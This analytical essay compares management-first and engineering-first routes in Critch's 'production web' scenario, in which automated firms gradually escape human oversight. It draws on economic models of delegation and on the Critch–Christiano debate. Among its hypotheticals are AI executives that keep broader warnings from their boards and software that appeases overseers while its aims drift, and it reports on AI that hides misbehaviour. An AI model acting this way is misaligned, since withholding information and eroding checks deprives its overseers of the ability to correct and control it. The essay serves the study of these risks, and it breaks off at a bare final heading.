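# Management-First and Engineering-First Routes into an AI Production Web

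## The production web story and its two starting points

The production web is a hypothetical network of automated companies that supply one another and can keep producing without human input. Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in an essay posted on LessWrong on March 31, 2021. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. In the production web stories, companies automate because they would lose business to faster rivals if they didn't, and together they form an economy that people can no longer steer. AI takes over corporate management first in one version and engineering first in another.

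Critch wrote for people who work on existential risk from AI (the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), and especially for AI researchers. In *TASRA* (2023), a later classification of large-scale AI risks, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell noted that most research papers on existential risk from AI dealt with a single AI system whose goals differ from those of its makers. The 2021 essay instead concerns "multipolar" futures, in which many powerful actors use AI and compete. Some of its stories unfold over years, and others within months.

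### The shared plot

All the slow versions begin when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build assistant software, and users find that the software can do almost all of their work. The software spreads through nearly every industry, and companies that hold back from adopting it begin to fall behind their competitors.

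The most automated companies can now respond faster and handle more deals, so they increasingly trade with one another. A small economy forms among companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything from the right materials. Once these companies can together supply everything they need, they form the production web. One of them then develops a second assistant for the kind of work the first did not cover. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers receive generous retirement packages.

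People stop understanding the companies before they lose control of them. Each company behaves roughly as if it were maximizing production in its industry, but its real objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters left over from the early days of the software. Because banks run by people are too slow, the companies switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the machines are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Courts offer little help because antitrust law is based mainly on harm to consumers, and goods are cheap and plentiful. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend too heavily on the companies' facilities to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

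The two starting points differ in only a few details.

| | Management-first route | Engineering-first route |
|---|---|---|
| First tool | A management assistant that recommends more profitable business decisions | A coding assistant that writes software from engineers' instructions |
| First jobs replaced | Managers at various levels, sometimes chief executives | Engineers at various levels, sometimes chief technology officers |
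| Second tool | An engineer-assistant, which can also upgrade the management assistant | A manager-assistant, which decides what to build next and instructs the coding assistant |

A third slow version ends the same way but changes the role of banks and governments. Banks automate to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports on spending. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind.

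Later retellings start in different places. Critch and Russell kept only the management-first route. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, a company automates one department at a time, starting with pricing and procurement, then moving to scheduling, logistics and customer service. It automates management only when human managers can no longer keep up with the rest of the company. This version fits neither of Critch's routes, because office and supply-chain work comes first and engineering plays little part.

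Critch estimated the danger in an October 2024 post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He gave a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligence systems and dies out as a result, and a further 50% chance that people cede control gradually and die out by about 2050, most likely by automating industries that can together sustain an economy without humans. These are personal estimates, and readers disputed them. One asked why technology advanced enough to run such an economy would not cause a faster catastrophe first. Critch agreed that it probably would if extinction came within a decade, but the 50% also covers slower extinction.

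The stories themselves are fiction and prove nothing. What can be examined is the mechanism that is supposed to drive them.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls that kind of mechanism a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front tends to choose the path and whoever is behind tends to follow, so different people may lead at different times and the group still arrives.

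Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay away from the restaurant while the others go. Critch similarly suspects that correcting or shutting down a particular AI system or company might not stop a harmful process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate. He therefore treats the problem as one of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which self-interested parties produce a desired result.

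Another of the essay's stories shows how little it can matter whether a person or a machine fills a role. Two hostile countries each build an AI system to detect an attack. In one variant, the system is set to retaliate automatically, malfunctions, and starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, human officers make the decision, but they rely on the same faulty system for their information and start the same war. Leaving the decision to a person doesn't prevent the war if that person cannot check what the system reports. In both variants, the underlying process is the same, with each country deterring large threats with large threats.

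Critch acknowledges that parts of the idea are older. In 2016, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote of an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and comes to disregard their values. In an earlier essay, "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander asked who perpetuates a system that everyone in it hates. Critch adds an emphasis on interchangeable roles, which he applies in claiming that it makes no difference whether management or engineering goes first. He does not consider all such processes harmful. He endorses a proposal for companies to compete at supplying AI regulation, because this competition could help regulators keep pace with the technology.

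### Competitive pressure as a control loop

A process that recovers from disturbances needs a mechanism that brings it back on course, which engineers call a control loop. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room cools, whatever the cause. In the production web stories, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. A company that keeps people in a slow step of its work loses orders to faster companies and must then automate the step or shrink. Either way, a larger share of the world's production passes to companies that do without people.

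According to Critch and Russell, the pressure acts in two ways. Companies automate internally to work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* illustrates the second with a steelmaker whose purchasing software requests quotes from hundreds of suppliers. Automated suppliers reply within seconds, while suppliers with human sales teams take hours or days. Within months the steelmaker buys only from automated suppliers, although nobody there decided to exclude people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. They also expect the same pressure to make firms that maintain strict human oversight fall behind firms that hand substantial control to AI.

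One might expect companies to stop once they could see where this was leading. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a formal model in which they do not. The harm in the model is lost consumer demand, since workers who lose their jobs spend less. There are N identical firms, and each chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves a firm the amount s but removes ℓ from the total demand on which all the firms depend. Because the firms split the market equally, the one that automates bears only ℓ/N of that loss. Each further task is also harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. As long as the answers lie between zero and one, the shares work out as follows:

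- The share that is most profitable for a single firm is (s − ℓ/N)/k.
- The share that would maximize the firms' combined profits is (s − ℓ)/k.
- The excess is therefore ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

The excess is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss, and it grows with the number of competitors. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them together. With two firms, the same formulas give one and a half times as much. A firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, so a voluntary agreement to limit automation would not last, because every signatory would gain by breaking it. Of the six policies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested, only a tax on automation equal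 to the harm each firm imposes on the others removed the excess.

The result supports Critch's control loop only by analogy. It applies to the loss of control if the harm from weak supervision falls mostly on outsiders. A company has good reason to keep people watching software that would otherwise waste its own money, but much less reason to consider its small contribution to an economy that nobody can steer. The model also assumes identical firms that respond fully to every incentive. Real companies with loyal customers or little competition can stay inefficient for years, which would at least delay the production web.

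### Oversight and the oversight gap

Comparing the two routes requires a more exact term than "control", and "oversight" is one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines it in a study of AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. By this definition, people have oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the results they want, for example by reviewing an AI system's output for errors. Both parts are necessary, so an engineer who understands a fault but has no authority to stop the release lacks oversight, as does a director who signs off on decisions without understanding them.

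Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs. Oversight capacity is how much people could supply, given their expertise, time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight that people actually achieve. If a company's purchasing software needs 100 hours of expert review a week, and the staff could supply 60 but supply only 40, the gap is 60 hours. Hiring more reviewers would raise capacity, but the gap would stay at 60 hours until the company put them to work. Chan and colleagues stress this point because organizations may forgo oversight they could supply, whether to save money or through negligence.

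Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It may narrow it by freeing people from routine tasks so that they have time for review. AI systems also leave detailed logs and can be monitored constantly, which human employees would not accept. But machines produce more work per hour for people to check, companies may cut the staff who could check it, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge they need to spot errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the last point more strongly, arguing that supervising an automated system wears down the skills that supervision requires and leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which those skills matter most.

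Chan and colleagues confined these definitions to AI R&D. Here they cover whole companies, so the process includes buying, hiring and investment as well as technical work, and the overseers include managers and directors as well as engineers. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) supports this wider use. Its argument about automated decisions that outpace people's ability to understand them applies wherever machines make decisions in bulk and individual people must approve them. Its historical example is high-frequency trading, which ran faster than anyone could supervise while humans remained formally responsible.

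Company law already assumes such a chain of supervision. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) explains that owners delegate decisions to managers because no fixed rule can cover every change of price, supplier or circumstance. Once software can handle enough of those changes, owners have less need of managers, and Fagan expects they could hand even broad monitoring of the business to machines. He gives the modest example of an automated newsletter that gathers articles, mails them to subscribers and collects payment indefinitely. He notes that no corporation has yet eliminated managerial discretion.

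This wider use is less precise, because demand for oversight is harder to measure in business decisions than in software. Reviewers can often test code before anyone relies on it, but a choice of supplier may look sound for a year before it proves to be a mistake. Even within AI R&D, demand is hard to measure because people disagree about how much productivity to give up for safety, so Chan and colleagues track changes in demand instead of trying to determine its absolute level. The two routes to a production web are likewise easier to compare by how quickly the gap widens on each.

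Two questions remain. Does the starting point change how quickly people lose oversight, even if competitive pressure leads both routes to the same end? And which route does current AI adoption resemble?

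## How oversight is lost when management is automated first

On the management-first route, software takes over supervision first. Managers make a company's decisions, and they are also the people who know enough about the company to explain it to its directors, so a company that replaces them with software loses its decision-makers and overseers at the same time.

### From advice to command

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the management assistant bases its recommendations on a company's cash flows, workflows, communications and relationships among staff. At this stage, managers still compare each recommendation with what they know of the people and the market, then accept or reject it.

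This changes when managers find that the software can direct their staff for them and even settle quarrels between colleagues. The managers are automating their own jobs, and at first they presumably keep the right to step in. But once they no longer assign the work or hear the complaints, they soon know less about their teams, while the software goes on reading everyone's messages. They could still give orders, but the orders would be less and less informed.

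The software then replaces managers at various levels, in some companies up to the chief executive. Critch does not say which levels go first. Middle managers matter for oversight because each layer summarizes the company for the layer above. Once the software replaces them, it writes those summaries. A human chief executive may keep all formal powers but know only what the software reports about the company.

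The automated companies' advantage comes partly from negotiation. Negotiation is management work, so deal-making software arrives early on this route. On the engineering-first route, companies have to use their coding software to build it.

Engineers keep their jobs for longer in this version, because a company in the production web develops the engineer-assistant only after the web has formed. Until then, human engineers maintain the software that runs their employers, and increasingly they take their instructions from it. They are the last people inside these companies who could inspect and change the software, although they don't choose what to build and may have no human manager to take a concern to. The engineer-assistant ends even this technical control, because it can upgrade the management assistant in their place.

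Boards of directors still exist near the end of the story, but they are worried and overwhelmed. The essay does not explain how directors with the power to dismiss an executive became so helpless, though Critch gave an explanation in the comments.

### How a board stops checking

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, asked why an automated chief executive that was on the board's side would not simply discuss the danger with the directors. Critch replied that by then the board would have told the executive to act too quickly for such conversations. He described how this would happen:

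1. At first the executive and the board hold check-ins, meetings in which the executive explains its decisions and takes correction. These keep its decisions closer to the directors' wishes than they would otherwise be.
2. The directors come to see the check-ins as slow and bureaucratic, and as a reason that the company is losing ground to its rivals.
3. They tell the executive to make more and more of its decisions without a check-in. It may warn them that the decisions will then match their wishes less well. They tell it to go ahead anyway, since "done is better than perfect".
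4. The executive obeys. Because it acts faster, it makes more of the trade-offs that the directors wish they did not have to make.
5. Other boards do the same. Each wishes the rest would stop, but neither the directors nor their executives manage to negotiate an agreement.

In this account, the executive follows its instructions, though it may argue against them, and each board acts sensibly given what its rivals are doing. But the boards have no agreement with one another. Critch pointed to antitrust law as an obstacle, since it restricts what competitors may agree on. He saw such an agreement as the way out, so he wanted more researchers to study how companies and countries that use AI could negotiate with one another.

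A voluntary promise to hold back would not last, as in the model of layoffs described earlier. A rule requiring every company to hold the same check-ins would remove the advantage of skipping them, at least among the companies it covered.

Restarting check-ins may also be harder than continuing them, although Critch did not discuss this. Directors who miss several meetings know less about the company, so the next meeting has to cover more and they understand less of it. That meeting can then seem to them an even worse use of time than the ones they skipped. A board that meant to drop check-ins for only one busy quarter could find that it had no practical way to resume them.

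### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A board that keeps its powers but loses control over decisions has only formal authority. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, doing so will probably make matters worse. The superior therefore approves whatever the subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority.

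Ordinary companies already work like this at several levels. Shareholders have limited control over directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny.

Aghion and Tirole built a model to show when this happens. Suppose that a board and an executive must choose one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates them. The model has these parts:

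- B is what the board gains from the project it would like best.
- E is the probability that the board finds out what the projects are worth. The board can raise E by working harder, but each increase takes more effort than the last.
- e is the probability that the executive finds out.
- α measures how closely the executive's aims match the board's. It lies between zero and one, and the executive's favorite project brings the board αB on average.

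If the board finds out, it picks its own favorite. If only the executive finds out, the board approves the executive's favorite. Before subtracting the cost of its effort, the board can therefore expect to gain

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Each unit increase in E brings the board a benefit of (1 − αe)B, and the board should keep investigating until the extra effort outweighs that benefit. The benefit shrinks as α or e rises, so a board has less reason to check on an executive that is well informed and shares its aims, and no reason if α and e both reach one. The executive has real authority whenever it is informed and the board is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, and therefore more often when the executive is better informed or shares more of the board's aims.

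A board can lose control of an automated company simply because the software improves, even if the board is neither lazy nor deceived. Better software makes each hour of checking less worthwhile, so a board that weighs its time carefully will check less.

Two extensions of the model, overload and urgency, add to the effect. A superior with many subordinates learns less about each, because attending to one makes it harder to attend to the others. A board whose executive makes many more decisions than a human would is in much the same position. Urgency matters because, when a product will soon be obsolete, investigating uses up much of the period in which it could earn money. The shorter that period, the sooner the superior gives up and approves the project, and if the superior's and subordinate's aims match closely enough, the superior approves it without investigating. Aghion and Tirole note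 that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it for lack of time.

The model assumes that the board knows α and so can relax its oversight by the right amount, an assumption that fits an automated company badly. Real directors would have to estimate how closely a piece of software shared their aims, and check-ins are one of the main ways they could do so. If they drop check-ins because the past ones went well, they may not notice when α falls, for example after an upgrade. The model can therefore justify fewer check-ins only while the board still knows how closely the executive shares its aims.

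Automating management may also remove one benefit of delegation. Human subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when their superiors interfere less, because their proposals are more likely to go through. Software may search for projects just as thoroughly however much the board interferes, in which case a board that interfered less would save time but would not get a more thorough search.

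A board can always step in later. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop the project afterward, but incurs a loss by doing so. Their examples are the impeachment of a president and the hostile takeover of a company. The superior intervenes only when the loss from doing nothing exceeds the loss from intervening. On the management-first route, the loss from intervening should grow over time, because fewer and fewer people know how to run the company without the software. The board would then tolerate larger and larger departures from its wishes before it used its formal authority.

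### Whether the executive is misaligned

Christiano disputed Critch's description of the executive as highly aligned, but not his account of how a board might behave. Critch had called the executive aligned because it kept the directors content with its decisions, given the competition they faced. An AI system is aligned to the extent that it does what the people it works for want. In Christiano's view, a system that keeps people content with each decision while moving further from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment, as is one that behaves well only when somebody can check. He thought this would happen if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies simply put existing machine learning systems in charge.

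He expected an aligned executive to tell the board where things were heading and ask for its help, since the outcome would be a catastrophe by the executive's standards as well as the directors'. He was also puzzled by how badly the shareholders do in the story. Competition explains why companies produce and invest a great deal, but not why they stop using the proceeds for their owners' benefit.

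Critch's defense was that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating "very nearly aligned" as "aligned" is unsafe. He pointed out that 1 raised to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is practically zero. His executive starts out highly aligned and loses some of that alignment each time the board gives up more of its supervision. Every board approves its own small losses while wishing that the others would stop. Later in the discussion he described the production web as misaligned with humanity as a whole, even though each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it continue, and they may set that standard too low.

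The arithmetic shows why small errors can matter, but not that they would build up in this way. In this calculation, each error multiplies the effect of the last, and nothing corrects them in between. Check-ins are meant to correct them, so the comparison suits a company that has abandoned check-ins much better than one that still holds them.

Christiano was willing to speak of degrees of alignment, and he agreed that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining, but he still considered the executive plainly misaligned. He also thought competition was a weaker force than Critch supposed, because keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a rich automated economy very little. Those who paid for it would fall behind their competitors only very slowly, unless alignment itself proved expensive.

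Another commenter suspected that the disagreement depended on how much work a check-in takes. If one team can do it in a couple of days, the executive needs only slight correction, and Critch's description seems fair. If it takes a substantial share of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's seems better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but thought competition would eventually make even a small delay too great a disadvantage.

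The guess is useful because the two possibilities call for different remedies. If check-ins stay easy, boards are able to oversee the executive but don't, so an agreement or a regulation could solve the problem. If check-ins become very hard, making them compulsory would produce meetings that the directors could not follow, and the remedy would have to be better ways of aligning the executive. The commenter thought it worth investigating whether people could stay safe through constant vigilance, but cited a later story by Christiano in which people try this and it works for a while before failing catastrophically.

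Another reader asked why the automated executives would not arrange an agreement themselves, since many of them would see the same danger. In Critch's scenario, the executive warns the board only that fewer check-ins will mean less control over its decisions. Christiano had in mind a warning about where the whole economy was going.

Aghion and Tirole's model gives some reason to doubt that an imperfectly aligned executive would volunteer the broader warning. In one part of the model, a subordinate has information that would help its superior investigate. If the subordinate shares it, the superior makes the decision more often, and the subordinate then gets on average only a fraction β of what its favorite project would have brought. If it keeps quiet, it is more likely to get that project through, provided that it has identified the project, which it does with probability e. The subordinate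 gains from sharing only if β is greater than e. For an executive that nearly always knows which project it wants, e is close to one, so it would gain from sharing only if β were even closer to one.

An executive that fully shared the board's aims would therefore speak up, as Christiano expected. But a highly capable one might keep quiet even if its aims differed only slightly, the kind of small difference that worried Critch. The result assumes the executive has something of its own to gain. Software whose only aim was to carry out the board's wishes would have no reason to hide anything.

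### Later versions of the route

Critch and Russell's 2023 version still automates management first, but introduces the engineer-assistant earlier. One company develops it as soon as the management software has begun to replace chief executives, before the production web forms. Almost every company either automates completely or closes before the automated ones begin to form a self-contained economy. Human engineers spend much less time working under automated managers in this version, so the last people with technical control over the software lose it sooner.

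The software also acquires its goals differently in the two versions of the story. In the 2021 version, its makers tuned it to produce whatever business practices proved productive. In the 2023 version, it learns by imitating human business leaders and ends up pursuing a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. Managers often value a larger or more prestigious company even if it earns no more, while shareholders, who want profit, may not. Aghion and Tirole treat such private rewards as the reason subordinates favor different projects from their superiors. Software trained on managers' decisions could learn to seek the same rewards. A company that replaced its managers with this software would then keep the old conflict between managers and owners, but the software would be much better informed than the managers were. This might partly explain why the shareholders in the story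 do so badly, although Critch and Russell do not draw that connection.

The assistant also appeals to managers because the decisions it recommends bring them good publicity and useful contacts. Managers are the people best placed to resist the software, so this gives them a personal reason not to.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, managers lose oversight because the work below them is automated first and becomes too fast to supervise. Purchasing software places hundreds of orders while human managers are still reviewing the first batch, so they have already lost real authority over purchasing by the time the company automates their jobs too. In Critch's version, by contrast, managers give their work to software that does it well.

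People keep the lowest-level jobs longest. The management software hires them through gig-work apps and sends detailed instructions to their phones, such as how many boxes to carry to which loading dock. They still work for the company but have no say in how it runs.

Owners also put pressure on the overseers. A chief executive who insists on human approval for major decisions sees competitors close deals in minutes that take her company hours, and shareholders revolt over the quarterly results. Policies requiring human approval remain mainly for appearance. AI systems write out their reasoning, as the law requires, but people find it harder and harder to understand the data behind it. Check-ins could continue on schedule, with a full explanation of every decision, and still give the directors little control. This is closer to the future that the commenter attributed to Christiano than to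 the one in which boards skip meetings they could have used to exercise control.

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), written with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes what companies could do with AI workers they can copy. He assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can do, including management and engineering, and does not discuss which is automated first. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, review every change to its code and handle every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything the copies saw. Patel thinks it could make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year on computing for that one role.

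A human chief executive has to leave most decisions to subordinates, but an automated one that can copy itself could examine everything. Real authority would therefore move from the divisions to the center of the company, though not to the board. Patel expects the conflict of interest between employees and the company to disappear, but adds in a footnote that the conflict between the automated executives and the outside shareholders would intensify, because the executives would suddenly know everything while the shareholders would know as little as they do now.

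Directors might also be able to read less of the company's internal communication. The copies would communicate largely by passing one another their internal numerical states, which carry more information than sentences do. Patel thinks companies might prefer messages made of separate symbols, because compressing an idea can improve it, but the symbols need not belong to any human language. The board would need a translator, and the obvious candidate is the executive it is supposed to oversee.

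Patel leaves the board's role open. The board might make all the decisions centrally, using $10 billion of computing to search possible plans for the year, or the company might let its departments compete for money and computing power. In either case, Patel expects profits and losses to keep the company's plans realistic. They would show whether customers were buying, but not whether the directors still understood the business. In Critch's account, boards give up check-ins precisely because companies that skip them do better in the market. Patel gave the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms would work.

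Losing real authority does not have to end in disaster. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, human experts watch over automated workflows and correct their errors until software takes over most of that work. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032. They have human boards that act rather like managers, and the companies are not very successful. Within several years, many companies have human directors and some human workers but almost no human managers. In 2041 almost every country still requires directors to be human, but the directors increasingly leave much or all of their work to AI.

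By then, no catastrophe has occurred. On average, the automated companies have caused less harm that could lead to a lawsuit than the human-run companies they replaced, although unethical and sometimes illegal conduct remains common. This story is no better as evidence than Critch's, but it shows that the harm in his version requires both the board's loss of control and an executive whose aims differ from what people need. Directors who have handed over their work are poorly placed to find out whether their executive has such aims.

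## How oversight is lost when engineering is automated first

On the engineering-first route, a company keeps its managers for longer but loses the people who understand its software. Its executives can still approve, refuse and cancel, but after a while nobody on staff can explain how the systems they are approving work.

### From writing code to choosing what to build

Critch wrote the engineering-first story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* by editing the management-first one, striking out some words and inserting others. In the edited story, the first tool writes code from engineers' instructions in ordinary language, rather than recommending business decisions. An engineer might ask for a program that reroutes trucks around a closed road, read the code, and correct it before anyone uses it.

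Engineers then find that the software can also run their projects, dividing up the work, deciding what to do first and judging when it is finished. Once the software does all this, engineers see the finished system but few of the choices that went into it. Companies go on to replace their engineers, sometimes including the chief technology officer.

Every business has to make deals with customers and other companies, so some use the coding assistant to build software that negotiates for them. The production web forms much as before. People are still in the chain at this point because they decide what to build and instruct the coding assistant, but the manager-assistant then takes over that job.

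The edited story doesn't make clear where the companies get their objectives. In the management-first version, the objectives are left over from the early management software. The engineering-first version refers back to the management-first version for details, but it has no early management software. Its objectives would presumably come from the negotiation software and the manager-assistant, which the coding assistant could have built to somebody's specification. If the coding assistant misread the specification, the engineers most likely to notice would already have left.

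### Authority without inspection

On the engineering-first route, executives decide what the software is for but do not understand it. On the management-first route, the remaining engineers understand the software but have little say in what it is for.

Managers still know which customers are unhappy and what rivals charge, and they can drop a product that sells badly. But they miss faults that don't show up in the results. Suppose a new billing system cuts a company's costs by a fifth, partly by refusing refunds to customers who are unlikely to complain. The chief executive sees the savings, but to find out how the system made them, she needs someone to examine it. The obvious candidate is the coding assistant that built it, which would also write any tests she asked for.

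A chief technology officer used to translate between the engineers and the board. Without one, the directors choose among the designs the assistant offers, relying on the assistant's descriptions of them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors keep formal authority over technical matters but lose real authority.

Using a second assistant from another supplier to check the first would help, but perhaps less than expected, because the tools in Critch's story are all variants of one published algorithm and might miss the same faults. Outside auditors would be more independent, but they would need engineering skills that fewer people would learn once companies had stopped paying for them.

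Even so, executives on this route start with an advantage over the boards described earlier. They still make the commercial decisions, so they can refuse to do business through a system they distrust, although the negotiation software weakens that power.

### Negotiation software as the bridge to management

A contract constrains production as well as setting a price. If a steelmaker's software commits the company to delivering 10,000 beams to a builder by March, the company has to buy ore, schedule its furnaces and perhaps turn another customer away. Its managers may still draw up the production plan, but they now have to fit it to commitments made by the software.

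A company can lose oversight this way without anyone proposing to automate management. Letting software direct the staff, as on the management-first route, clearly changes who runs the company, and a board might debate it. But a tool that answers customers faster looks like an ordinary engineering project. The people who approve it would probably ask what it costs and whether it works, but might never discuss how much authority it should have to commit the company.

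The negotiation software can be read as a step toward automated management because of what it does and because it appears before the web forms, well before the manager-assistant. Critch gives it a single sentence and doesn't describe it this way. By the time a company installs a manager-assistant, machines may already be settling what it sells, to whom and on what terms. In that case, the manager-assistant only has to work out what the company must build to keep its promises.

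Companies could limit the software, for example by requiring a manager's signature on large contracts. Competition would work against such limits, because customers in a hurry would go to suppliers that could commit at once.

In another of Critch's stories, negotiation is automated before engineering. A company called CoinMart releases free bargaining software to promote a digital currency, and developers use it to build organizations that broker deals by email without any staff. Within a week, most of these organizations discover that better bargaining methods would earn them more, so they buy computing power to experiment with. Many then start their own AI research programs, which develop the ability to write software. By day 150, the organizations have arrangements with almost every major company. In both stories, negotiation and engineering are closely linked because every company needs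 to negotiate and gains by doing it better.

Some negotiations may take much longer to automate than others. A commenter on a later post by Critch pointed out that mining companies succeed partly because they are good at getting government permits, which is not a typical software problem. Software would probably handle routine purchases first, while people continued to negotiate deals that depend on trust or politics. There may be few such deals, but a production web could not do without some of them, such as permits for land and water.

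### Automated engineers that improve their own tools

A coding assistant is software, so the companies that make it can use it to improve it. The better version can then make the next improvement sooner. This loop can start with the first tool on the engineering-first route, but on the management-first route it can't start until the engineer-assistant exists.

Critch does not say that the engineering software is used to improve itself. The management-first version mentions that the engineer-assistant can upgrade the management software, but he struck out that line when he wrote the engineering-first version and put nothing similar in its place. The loop is a reasonable inference, since rival software makers would be unlikely to leave their best tool unused. It would run mainly inside those few companies and reach everyone else as upgrades. A mining company might have only just learned how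 one version behaves when the next arrives.

The loop should be strongest in AI R&D automation, where the product is AI itself. Chan and colleagues divide AI R&D into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. Ranking ideas is close to management because it determines where money and computing power go. In one early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Companies that automate this kind of engineering therefore automate some management too.

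Chan and colleagues list ways in which automating AI R&D could change the oversight gap in either direction:

| Part of the gap | How it could narrow | How it could widen |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, or the oversight people achieve | Researchers have more time for review. AI systems leave detailed records, and people can monitor them constantly. AI speeds up work on automated oversight tools. | Results become harder to understand, and errors harder to notice. Companies employ fewer researchers. Those who remain lose touch with the code or stop supervising the AI. Rapid progress leads to hasty decisions. |
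| Demand | More capable AI may make fewer errors than people do. | AI may make more errors than people do. It produces more work to check. Each decision may have larger consequences. |

Most of the narrowing effects depend on how a company uses its opportunities. A researcher who no longer has to write routine code could review the AI's work or start on the next model, and Chan and colleagues note that the second choice could raise demand by speeding up progress. Detailed records help only if somebody reads them. But the extra work that needs checking arrives whether or not the company has planned for it. Under competitive pressure, the widening effects therefore seem more likely to outweigh the narrowing ones unless a rule or a customer requires the company to spend more on oversight.

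Automated oversight tools could change this, because a company can run more copies of them as its output grows. Chan and colleagues compare them to high-level programming languages. Programmers rarely read the machine code a compiler produces, yet the software does roughly what they intended. But a coding assistant's behavior comes from training rather than from fixed rules like a compiler's. Safety may also improve more slowly than other abilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehavior.

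AI R&D automation could also weaken society's oversight of a company, even if the company's executives remain in control. If it needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people might decide whether to build a dangerous capability, with hardly anyone in a position to object.

The loop now seems to be running. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings: Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Much of the evidence came from tasks with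 clear answers, so the figure may not apply to messier work.

The assessment also shows how competition can limit outside oversight. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that the company has already crossed it, but outsiders have to judge that disagreement without the redacted evidence.

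Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* in September that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. Alongside these figures, OpenAI's chief scientist published a call for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. The boards in Critch's story similarly wish that everyone would slow down, even as their own companies speed up.

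### A board that still chooses the direction

In May 2022, Critch described a future in which a highly capable company's leaders still decide what it does. He called a technology company "fully general" if it could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year of effort, once its board and chief executive agreed to try. A company that could do this but held back, perhaps to avoid regulators' attention, would still qualify. He called a company's transition to this state a "tech company singularity." In 2021 he had predicted one between 2030 and 2035, and by April 2022 he had moved the range to 2027 to 2033.

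Critch thought a company might become fully general before anyone built AI that matched all human abilities, or by using AI that was general but not autonomous. The company could then support regulation against uncontrollable systems, or keep making useful products that people could control. He considered these possibilities humanity's best chance of survival, and wanted scientists, regulators, investors and the public to push companies toward them.

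Critch's definition of a fully general company assumes that the board chooses the company's direction, so it is not evidence that boards will keep choosing. The definition also requires the company to carry out the board's choice. When asked about this, Critch said that a company whose employees refused to go along would have failed. But the directors need not understand how the company does what they ask. They could order it to start building ships, receive excellent ones, and still have to rely on the coding assistant's account of how the shipyard's systems work. A fully general company could therefore exist well along the engineering-first route, with a board that sets its direction but cannot check its systems.

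### AI 2027

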